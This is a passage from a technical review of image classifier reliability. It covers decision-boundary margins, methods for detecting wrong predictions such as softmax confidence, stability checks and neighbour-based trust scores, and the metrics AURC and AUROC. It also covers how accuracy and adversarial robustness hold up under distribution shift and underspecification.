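In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked margins, the distances from images to the decision boundary, during training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Margins jumped after the first pass through the data and then shrank, even while test accuracy was still improving. They did not differ significantly between training and test images, so ordinarily trained networks may not share the tendency of adversarially trained networks to be more robust on their training images. Adversarial training kept the average margin much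 larger.

In both kinds of training, misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, as De Palma and colleagues had found for MNIST. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss penalises mistakes, which makes training push the boundary towards misclassified images. When the boundary passes an image, the image becomes correctly classified but is still close to it.

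The networks were usually highly confident about both groups, so high confidence doesn't imply a large margin. A classifier's scores can rise steeply just beyond its boundary. If the logistic classifier in the linear example used e^−100x instead of e^−x, it would be 99.3% confident only 0.05 from the boundary.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the boundary in many directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, the search found the closest boundary point, then the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. With standard training, 98 of the 100 images had a boundary point within an L2 distance of 0.25 in the first direction, and 89 had one in the tenth. Within 0.5, all 100 images had one in each of the first ten directions. With adversarial training, 28 images had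 one within 0.5 in the first direction, and 4 had one in the tenth.

These distances are tiny compared with the distances between photographs. Very few of the 79 million pictures in Tiny Images were within 3.0 of any CIFAR-10 test image. So an ordinary image that a standard network classifies correctly is usually near the network's decision boundary.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled random combinations of the 50 directions and found that the boundary was usually close in those directions too. They take this as evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated points. Random noise can still easily miss these regions, because a random change in 3,072 dimensions puts only about 13% of its length into any particular 50 of them. The study included only correctly classified images, so we can't tell from it whether misclassified images lie closer to the boundary.

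### How errors can be confident and far from the boundary

Misclassified images have been found to have smaller margins on average, but individual errors can still have large ones. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test inputs right, and those 950 have an average margin of 1.0. Of its 50 errors, 45 have a margin of 0.2 and five have a margin of 3.0. The average margin of the errors is 0.48, about half that of the correct answers. But any margin threshold low enough to accept a typical correct answer would also accept those five errors.

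The two groups of errors can have different causes. The decision boundary is likely to be roughly in the right place where training data are plentiful, and most mistakes there lie in thin slivers beside it. Where there are no data, the boundary can be wrong by any distance or missing, as it would be in the linear example if the correct label switched back to red at 10. A test set collected in the same way as the training set will contain mostly the first kind of error, so we can learn little about the second from its averages.

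Virani and colleagues tested a network on data about the stability of electricity grids, accepting a prediction only if its softmax confidence was above a threshold. On ordinary test inputs, 66.1% of predictions passed, and 99.5% of those were correct. After they added large random noise to the inputs, 93.3% passed, but only 43.3% of those matched the original labels. Some of the noisy inputs may no longer have had a meaningful label, so the 43.3% figure is hard to interpret. But the network was confident more often on these inputs, which resembled nothing in its training data, than on ordinary ones, whereas a check for nearby training examples accepted only 0.1% of the noisy inputs.

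If 2% of future inputs are this unfamiliar and the classifier gets half of them wrong, those errors add one percentage point to its pmi, however large its margins are on those inputs.

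## Which signals show that a particular prediction is likely to be wrong?

On ordinary inputs, the best single signal is usually the classifier's confidence. The lower it is, the more likely the prediction is wrong. Confidence can be very misleading on attacked or very unfamiliar inputs. For those inputs, it may help to check whether the prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly, or whether similar training examples have the predicted label.

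A detector uses such a signal to compute a score for the new input, without using the correct label. It accepts the prediction if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it rejects the prediction, and the input goes to a person or a slower model.

### How to score a detector

Scoring a detector requires labelled test inputs, with their predictions ranked from most to least trusted. Suppose there are ten predictions, and the seventh and tenth are wrong. Coverage is the share of predictions that the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among those accepted.

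| Predictions accepted | 1 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Risk | 0% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 11.1% | 20% |

The average of the ten risks, called the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), is 5.8%, and lower is better. A perfect ranking, with both errors last, would score 3.1%, and random rankings would average 20%. An accuracy–rejection curve shows the same information by plotting the accuracy of the remaining predictions as more are rejected. The area under it here is 94.2%.

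Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen error. Here the correct prediction ranks higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend AURC because some detectors also change the classifier, and AUROC can be higher for a classifier that makes extra errors if they are easy to spot. If retraining corrects the tenth prediction in the example, one error remains instead of two, but the AUROC falls to 0.667 because the corrected error was the easy one to spot. The AURC improves to 4.8%.

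### Softmax confidence

The simplest detector compares the largest softmax probability with a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 72%, the detector rejects the prediction. This needs almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already computed the probabilities.

Rounding can make a classifier's confidence less useful for spotting errors. Computers round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among the most confident predictions. Jaeger and colleagues found that at the usual 32-bit precision, rounding affected 82% of the CIFAR-10 predictions of a vision transformer, a type of image network. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949.

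### Stability around the new input

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, propose a detector for aircraft systems based on probabilistic robustness. It works in four steps:

1. Classify the new input.
2. Make 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of it within an L∞ ball of radius ε.
3. Count how many copies get the same label.
4. Accept the prediction if the count is above a threshold.

Each class has its own ε and threshold, chosen in advance on a set of correctly classified images and attacked versions of them. The procedure tries every combination and keeps the one with the highest value of

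0.3 × (share of genuine images accepted) + 0.7 × (share of attacked images rejected).

The weights reflect the view that accepting an attacked image is the worse mistake. A variant uses two thresholds and sends only the inputs between them to a person.

For a CIFAR-10 network with 88% accuracy, DEM rejected 88% to 99% of attacked images, depending on the class. It accepted 99% of unaltered frog images but only 51% of unaltered cat images. Across all ten classes, it rejected about 26% of the unaltered images, although the network had labelled them all correctly. Katz and colleagues say the results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards.

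The experiment also excluded all test images that were misclassified before the attack, so it shows how well DEM detects attacks but not whether it detects ordinary mistakes. DEM would miss every mistake of the always-dog classifier, because that classifier would always get 1,000 matches out of 1,000.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a stability check on ordinary mistakes. The check applied six mild changes to each image, such as a 2° rotation and JPEG compression, and scored how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence moved. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.819 for this score and 0.876 for softmax confidence, which was better in all 16. The stability check also took 8 to 15 times as long. The AUROC gap was smaller, at 0.016, for networks trained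 end to end on CIFAR-10.

Stability, measured as the share of changes that left the label intact, was no better than guessing at identifying errors among predictions with at least 90% softmax confidence (AUROC 0.508).

There is a mathematical reason for this. Let the lead be the gap between the top two class scores before softmax, and let Δ be the list of changes in all the scores when the image changes. The label can flip only if

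lead ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

The classifier's output already contains the lead, so stability adds information only if the scores of wrong predictions move more than those of right predictions with the same output. Among predictions with similar leads, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

In an extreme case, one network was only 62.9% accurate on a set of retinal scans but kept its label under 91.3% of the changes. The rotation had no effect on these small images. Even if every flip under the other five changes had happened on a wrong prediction, the wrong predictions would still have kept their label about 72% of the time.

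Softmax confidence is a poor signal on attacked images because the attack distorts it. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the stability score separated attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. An AUROC below 0.5 means the network tended to be *more* confident on the attacked images than on the clean ones. An attacker who knows about the stability check can evade it, but such attacks fool the classifier much less often.

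### Agreement with nearby training data

The trust score, which Virani and colleagues cite from a 2018 paper by Heinrich Jiang and colleagues, compares an input's distances to the classes in the training data:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

If an input is 2 away from the nearest dog in the training data and 6 away from the nearest cat, the prediction "dog" scores 6/2, or 3, and "cat" scores 2/6, or one third. The method discards training examples that are outliers in their own class before measuring these distances. One weakness is that the ratio doesn't show how large the distances are. An input 200 away from the nearest dog and 600 away from the nearest cat also scores 3 for "dog", though it may be neither.

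The epistemic classifier of Virani and colleagues, from the previous section, avoids this by requiring training examples within a fixed distance. It returns "I know" only if there are such examples in every chosen layer of the network and they all have the predicted label. If the nearby examples all have other labels, it returns "I don't know", just as it does when there are none.

The distance has to be tuned because no input has neighbours at a very small distance, and every input has neighbours from every class at a very large one. Virani and colleagues choose the distance that gives the most "I know" verdicts on a validation set.

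On ordinary MNIST digits, the neighbour check did no better than softmax. It marked 59.0% of predictions "I know", and 99.7% of those were correct. A softmax threshold tuned for similar coverage accepted 62.2%, of which 99.8% were correct. On attacked digits, however, the softmax threshold accepted 85.1% of predictions, only 2.6% of them correct, while the neighbour check accepted almost none. On attacked traffic signs, the softmax threshold accepted 63.1% and the neighbour check 14.0%, and nearly all the predictions that either method accepted were wrong.

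### How much the learned distribution would have to change

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, perturb what the classifier has learned rather than its input. Their method needs a generative classifier, which estimates the joint probability p(k, x) of each class k and the features x. They measure how wrong these estimates could be before the prediction changes.

Suppose a fraction ε of the learned distribution is replaced by some other distribution. The worst replacement puts all its probability on the runner-up class with exactly the features of this input. If d is the difference between the joint probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, the runner-up catches up when (1 − ε)d = ε, which gives

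ε = d/(1 + d).

For example, if the joint probabilities are 0.06 for "ill" and 0.02 for "healthy", the classifier's confidence in "ill" is 75% and ε is about 3.8%. For a patient with a much rarer set of features, the joint probabilities might be 0.0006 and 0.0002. The confidence is still 75%, but ε is only 0.04%, so a tiny error in the learned distribution could change the prediction. Unlike confidence, ε therefore depends on how common the input is.

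One experiment compared rankings of predictions based on uncertainty with rankings based on robustness. It used artificial data with four features and three classes, and naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class. The training sets had only 25 to 100 examples, some from a shifted distribution. As the sets got smaller and the shift larger, the uncertainty rankings got worse, while the robustness rankings held up until the most extreme case.

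On real data the results were closer. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) compares the two signals on 14 tabular classification tasks by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. Entropy, an uncertainty measure that is highest when all classes are equally probable, beat the robustness measure above on 11 tasks. A weighted average of the two signals' rankings beat both signals on eight tasks, by at most 0.014.

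Small differences in area can matter at a particular rejection rate. On a breast cancer dataset, the area was 0.9978 for the combination and 0.9968 for entropy alone. But when each method rejected about 10% of cases, the combination left fewer than half as many errors as entropy did.

So the signals seem complementary, at least for simple classifiers. It is unclear how much of this carries over to deep networks, because an ordinary image network estimates the probability of each class *given* the image and has no joint distribution to perturb.

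### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Many detectors flag unfamiliar inputs instead of errors. Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 950 familiar inputs wrong and 20 of 50 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject all 50, which would catch only 20 of the 60 errors and discard 30 correct predictions. The error rate among accepted predictions would fall from 6.0% to 4.2%.

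The stated purpose of research on unfamiliar inputs is usually to catch a classifier's failures, but Jaeger and colleagues criticise its tests for giving a detector credit for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. It is also often unclear what counts as unfamiliar. For example, a classifier trained on some species of ape may still correctly label a new species "ape".

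They therefore compared detectors from several research fields by how well they caught actual errors. The benchmark covers six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. It also includes corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. None of the specialised methods beat softmax confidence across all these conditions. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the correct class, had an AURC of 14.3% on ordinary wildlife photographs, compared with 6.2% for softmax.

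The table compares softmax with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Both methods used vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | AURC, softmax | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unfamiliar subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
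| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The last three rows include images for which no answer can be right and leave out familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Distance helped with two of these three sets but did worse everywhere else.

Newer work suggests that distance is more useful alongside confidence than in place of it. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that most feature-based detectors add little because they measure how well separated the classes are, which softmax already reflects. They instead measure how typical an input is of its predicted class, using the part of the features outside the main pattern of the training data. Adding this measure to softmax matched or improved the result in 382 of 385 comparisons under distribution shift.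 The largest gains came on natural shifts, such as photographs of objects in unusual positions. The count includes ties and doesn't show the size of the gains, but the three losses were tiny.

Another approach is to check separately whether an input is familiar and whether the classifier is accurate on similar inputs. Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, do this for a model that predicts how multiple sclerosis will progress. To check familiarity, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. To check accuracy, they measure how often the classifier was right on the most similar training patients. A second model learns to predict the result of this accuracy check, so hospitals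 can use the method without access to the training records.

The accuracy check would be of little use for a deep network that makes no mistakes on its training data, because accuracy would be 100% in every neighbourhood. Using labelled examples held out from training would avoid this problem.

### What rejection can buy

Rejecting doubtful predictions and asking for help avoids some errors, but it also rejects some correct answers. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) report both effects in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*. Their detector, SPROUT, combines confidence, agreement with other classifiers, reconstruction error and several other signals, using a model trained on the errors of eight classifiers on 29 datasets. They then tested it on four more. The table shows two of those results, both on network-attack data, and the results of Virani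 and colleagues' neighbour check on MNIST. All figures are shares of all inputs.

| Classifier and detector | Errors before rejection | Inputs rejected | Errors still accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with SPROUT (SDN20) | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree with SPROUT (UNSW) | 14.8% | 12.4% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Neural network with neighbour check (MNIST) | 4.0% | 41.0% | 0.2% | 37.2% |

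The first result is almost ideal, although the system still needs another way to handle more than a fifth of its inputs. In the second, SPROUT halved the errors but also rejected many correct answers. In the third, accepted errors fell by a factor of about 20, but someone else had to handle two in five digits.

Whether rejecting inputs is worthwhile depends on what happens to them next. A hospital can ask a specialist to look at a scan, but a car at a junction may have no better classifier and no time to wait. Any mistakes the fallback makes also count towards the error rate of the whole system.

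The detector itself can be wrong about the next input. If it catches a share c of the classifier's errors, then

probability of an accepted error on the next input = pmi × (1 − c).

With a pmi of 5% and c = 90%, the classifier gives a wrong answer that the detector accepts on 0.5% of inputs. Reliability now depends on this rate rather than on how often the classifier is wrong. Estimating it still takes labelled inputs from the operational profile, and c can be estimated only from the errors among them, which may be few. If a test of 1,000 inputs produces 50 errors and the detector catches 45, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 78% to 97%. At a pmi of 5%, the rate of accepted errors could then be between about 0.2% and 1.1%.

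If we try many detectors on the same labelled inputs, one may look good by luck, which makes its estimated error rate less certain. *ShiftGuard* (2026) studies whether adding feature distance to confidence lets a system accept more predictions at a fixed error rate, and it corrects for this selection effect across 315 rules. If a single rule, chosen in advance, accepts 250 calibration images without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on accepted predictions is below 1.2%. If the rule is one of 315 candidates, the correction raises that limit to 3.4%.

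The value of c also depends on the mix of errors. A softmax threshold that catches nearly all mistakes on ordinary digits misses most mistakes on attacked digits, so a value measured on one kind of input doesn't apply to the other.

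## What happens to robust classifiers when operational inputs differ from the test set?

When inputs differ from the test set, robust classifiers usually become less accurate, as ordinary ones do, and less robust. Resistance to small worst-case perturbations helps with some natural changes, such as the slight differences between neighbouring video frames, but it seems to help much less with new cameras, places and dates. Accuracy on the original test set often predicts accuracy on the new inputs better than this resistance does.

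### Three kinds of change

The previous sections dealt mostly with worst-case perturbations inside a norm ball. A synthetic corruption, such as blur or artificial fog, alters an existing photograph using a fixed procedure. A natural change involves only unmodified photographs, for example from another camera, country or season.

Natural changes often move an image outside the norm ball. For example, if a longer exposure raises every pixel value by 20 steps out of 255, the new image is outside the usual L∞ ball with a radius of 8 steps, though people would hardly notice the difference.

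Differences between operational inputs and the test set also tend to lie in different directions from attacks. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple mathematical model. Each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, and a flat boundary lies midway between them. If each class centre is 2σ from the boundary, accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%.

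If conditions change and the centres move by 2σ, in the worst case they move straight to the boundary and accuracy falls to 50%. If they move in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, only about 1/55 of the movement is towards or away from the boundary, so accuracy changes by about 0.2 percentage points. Training against the worst direction therefore protects against a movement that hardly ever happens by chance.

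A natural change can also do harm by making the classes harder to tell apart. If the centres move 30% closer together, accuracy falls to Φ(1.4), or 91.9%. This shift lowers the accuracy of every flat boundary that was better than guessing, and it can happen without anyone searching for a harmful direction.

### New test sets from the same sources

Even a new test set from the same source can lower accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, and two team members labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels.

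Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled.

Chance can't explain drops this large, because the sampling error was only about one point either way. A decade of tuning on the same test images doesn't seem to explain them either. Tuning should have made newer classifiers gain less on the new images than on the old ones, but each point gained on the original test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, ImageNet accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

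Later work has explained much of the ImageNet drop. The comparison had controlled for selection frequency, a measure of image quality based on how often people agree that an image shows the stated class. These ratings are noisy, so images chosen for high ratings are on average less clear than their ratings suggest. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for the resulting bias. This left only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

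Images that fit several labels may explain some of the rest. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, 2024) cites work suggesting that the old and new sets differ in how many such images they contain. If an image shows two objects and the classifier names the one that isn't the official label, the mistake may not matter in use.

These corrections make the classifiers look better, but the original test score is still not a safe estimate of pmi, because the images in use may be harder than the test images.

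### Accuracy on the line

The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed on the rebuilt test sets. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that

new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%,

so a classifier that scored 95% on the original set would score about 88% on the new one.

Miller and colleagues looked for similar lines across more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They first converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, which makes the lines straighter. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that a line accounts for.

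| Original images | New images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

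On tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, models' accuracy had no precise linear relationship with their accuracy on images from familiar hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

The Gaussian noise result fits the mathematical model, which predicts a line only if the data's pattern of variation keeps its shape. Ordinary Gaussian noise, unlike photographs, varies equally in all directions. When the team instead added noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93.

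Where there is a line, choosing the classifier with the best ordinary test score is a good strategy. But the line doesn't reveal the new error rate in advance, because finding its slope and height takes labelled images from the new distribution. (Correcting a confidence bound for a changed profile is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

Measuring agreement between classifiers can reduce the need for labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts accuracy under a shift from how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which an engineer can measure on unlabelled operational inputs. This agreement also tends to follow a line. The method depends on accuracy following a line too, so it would be risky for something like the tissue images.

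*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which models that do better on the original distribution do worse on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. A network can fit a wrongly labelled image by using irrelevant details, and its answers may then be wrong when those details change.

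### Does synthetic robustness carry over?

A robust classifier could still have an advantage if it did better on new images than its original accuracy predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this advantage effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy that the line predicts.

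They also measure relative robustness, which is how much a robustness method changes a given network's accuracy on the new images. The two measures can conflict, because a method that lowers original accuracy a lot and new accuracy a little leaves the network above the line but making more mistakes than before. Relative robustness is the measure that matters for pmi.

The study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, and 86 of the models used a method meant to increase robustness. Effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set correlated only weakly with robustness to synthetic corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with robustness to attacks (−0.05). Training on much more data helped most consistently, but the gains were small. At best, it reduced the accuracy drop on the rebuilt test set from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one network trained on 300 times more data than usual did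 not improve.

Adversarial training helped with some natural changes, as the table shows. On the video datasets, a network passes only if it labels every frame in a short stretch of video correctly. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Test images | Adversarially trained networks | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | Average | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
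| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | Average | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Best single network | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

On video, the networks were more consistent than their accuracy predicted, but they still got fewer stretches right than the same kind of network without adversarial training. (The averages for relative robustness cover only one network design, ResNet-50.)

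The best adversarially trained network gained accuracy on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment, which trains networks on heavily altered copies of the training images, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points when combined with another augmentation method. The highest accuracy without extra data, 57.8%, came from a network trained partly on adversarial examples. Perhaps these methods make networks rely less on fine texture, which the drawings in ImageNet-R often lack.

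Developers can also train a classifier for a specific change in its inputs, but only if they know which change to expect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that first learns how a natural condition such as snow alters an image, then trains a classifier on difficult alterations of that kind. On photographs of street signs, classifiers trained this way did comparatively well in heavier snow than they had trained on.

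### How robustness itself changes

Measuring adversarial robustness on the original test set doesn't establish how robust a network will be under other conditions. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks, nearly all trained to resist attacks, under 23 shifts in the images. Eight of these were natural, such as rebuilt test sets and photographs of objects in unusual positions, and 15 were synthetic corruptions. They also tried six types of attack that the networks had not been trained to resist.

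The shifts lowered accuracy under attack by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained at an L∞ radius of 8/255 and 27 points for ImageNet networks at 4/255. The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 networks, where "Shifted" is the average over natural changes and corruptions.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shifted | Under attack, original | Under attack, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
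| Most robust on the original images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| HAT, another adversarial method | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| Standard adversarial training (small network) | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck, built to resist corruptions | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

CARD-Deck led a public leaderboard for robustness to corruptions, but attacks almost always succeed against it. Without an attacker, it mislabels 16.5% of the shifted images, compared with 24.0% for the most robust network. CARD-Deck is therefore the better choice for an engineer who expects these shifts and no attackers.

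Li and colleagues found no clear correlation between CIFAR-10 networks' robustness to attacks on the original images and their accuracy on the shifted ones. For ImageNet the correlation was weak. Accuracy on the original images predicted accuracy on the shifted images for most shifts, and robustness on the original images predicted robustness on the shifted ones. Adversarial training made shifted accuracy more predictable under some corruptions. With Gaussian noise, R² rose from almost 0 for ordinary networks to about 0.8 for adversarially trained ones.

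Robustness gained on the original test set can carry over very weakly to shifted images. In artificial fog, an ImageNet network gains only about one point of robustness for every ten it gains on clear images. If these trends continued until a network was perfectly robust on the original test set, its average robustness on shifted images would be only about 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. These figures extrapolate from existing methods, so a new method could do better.

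Averages also hide some sudden failures. Gaussian noise lowered the robustness of CIFAR-10 networks by 9 points on average, but HAT's fell by 46. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a network may cope with one degree of a shift and fail at a slightly stronger one, so a test in light fog may be a poor predictor of performance in thick fog.

There has been some progress since. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines several separately trained learners into one network, reports 77.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruptions, compared with 75.2% for standard adversarial training. The network still mislabels more than a fifth of these images, even without an attack.

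### Large pretrained models

Many newer classifiers start from a network already trained on a very large collection of images. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on the task itself.

Pretraining usually improves accuracy on both the original and the new images. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested combinations of shifts. With one training method, starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights raised average accuracy from 57.6% to 80.8% on datasets with controlled shifts, and from 48.9% to 65.9% on real-world ones. Large general-purpose models also did well on the controlled datasets but were often less effective on the real-world ones, and simple augmentation of the training images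 sometimes beat them.

Recent evidence on adversarial training of vision-language models is mostly discouraging. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 of these models, including versions of CLIP further trained to resist adversarial attacks. These versions were about as accurate as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but less accurate on two other sets. They scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, which contains difficult unaltered photographs, and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat labelled "dog". SigLIP2, a newer model with different training data and a different loss, did best overall.

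We can't use these test sets to estimate how often the models would fail in use, because the images were chosen to be hard. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that the older network ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks somewhat better than ResNet-50 gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for every point they gained on ImageNet, so much of ImageNet-A's difficulty is specific to ResNet-50. The comparison between standard and adversarially trained CLIP is more informative than the scores themselves.

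*OODBench* (2026) also reports that all ten leading vision-language models it tested scored much lower on unfamiliar images. On a task with two possible answers, one open model was right 85.2% of the time on familiar images and 40.2% on the hardest unfamiliar ones. Guessing would score 50%, so these images probably contain cues that point to the wrong answer. If such images made up 1% of the operational profile and the rest were familiar, the model's accuracy would fall only from 85.2% to 84.7%.

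### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

Two networks from the same training procedure can have the same test accuracy but behave differently after the input distribution shifts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which of these networks the engineer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.

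Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves the test score. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The ink helps to predict the labels in that dataset, so training favours networks that use it. With underspecification, a network that ignores the shortcut could score just as well, but nothing in the training or testing favours that network.

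To see how much the random seed matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images.

| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Severe pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
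| Severe loss of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings and positions) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The effect on ObjectNet's natural photographs was much smaller, but still larger than chance would explain. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

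This is consistent with the finding that accuracy follows a line, because the lines come from models whose accuracies differ widely, often by tens of points. The 50 networks differed by a fraction of a point on the original test set, so a line would predict nearly the same new accuracy for all of them, and most of the remaining variation comes from something the original test set doesn't measure.

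The same team found the problem in medical systems. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Performance varied significantly more between networks on these images than on the standard test set. The confidence estimates of two networks were about equally accurate for every familiar camera but clearly differed in accuracy for the new one. For ten skin-condition classifiers, accuracy on one skin type also seemed to depend on the random seed, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.03 in an exploratory test of several skin types).

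An engineer can train several networks and compare them on labelled images from the intended site. Without such images, the engineer cannot tell which to use among networks that perform equally well on the test set.

### Do different measures of reliability rise together?

If one measure could stand in for the others, testing would be much simpler. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, checked this on more than 500 models for three real tasks: identifying animals in wildlife photographs, classifying satellite images and finding cancer in tissue images. They measured five properties:

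- accuracy on new images from the training distribution;
- the share of that accuracy that remains after a shift, averaged over two natural shifts and mild synthetic corruption;
- the share that remains under attack, at an L∞ radius of 3/255;
- calibration, meaning how well the model's confidence matches its actual accuracy;
- how well its outputs separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Most pairs of the five properties were only weakly correlated, with R² below 0.2. On all three tasks, models that kept more of their accuracy after a shift also tended to be better calibrated, a correlation due mainly to the fine-tuned pretrained models. Accuracy and robustness to attack had a weak negative correlation. A few other correlations appeared on only one task.

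This is compatible with accuracy following a line, because Corso and colleagues measured the share of accuracy that survives a shift, not accuracy after the shift. They also subtracted the average for each family of training methods before calculating the correlations, so a method that improved two properties at once would not show up as a correlation between them.

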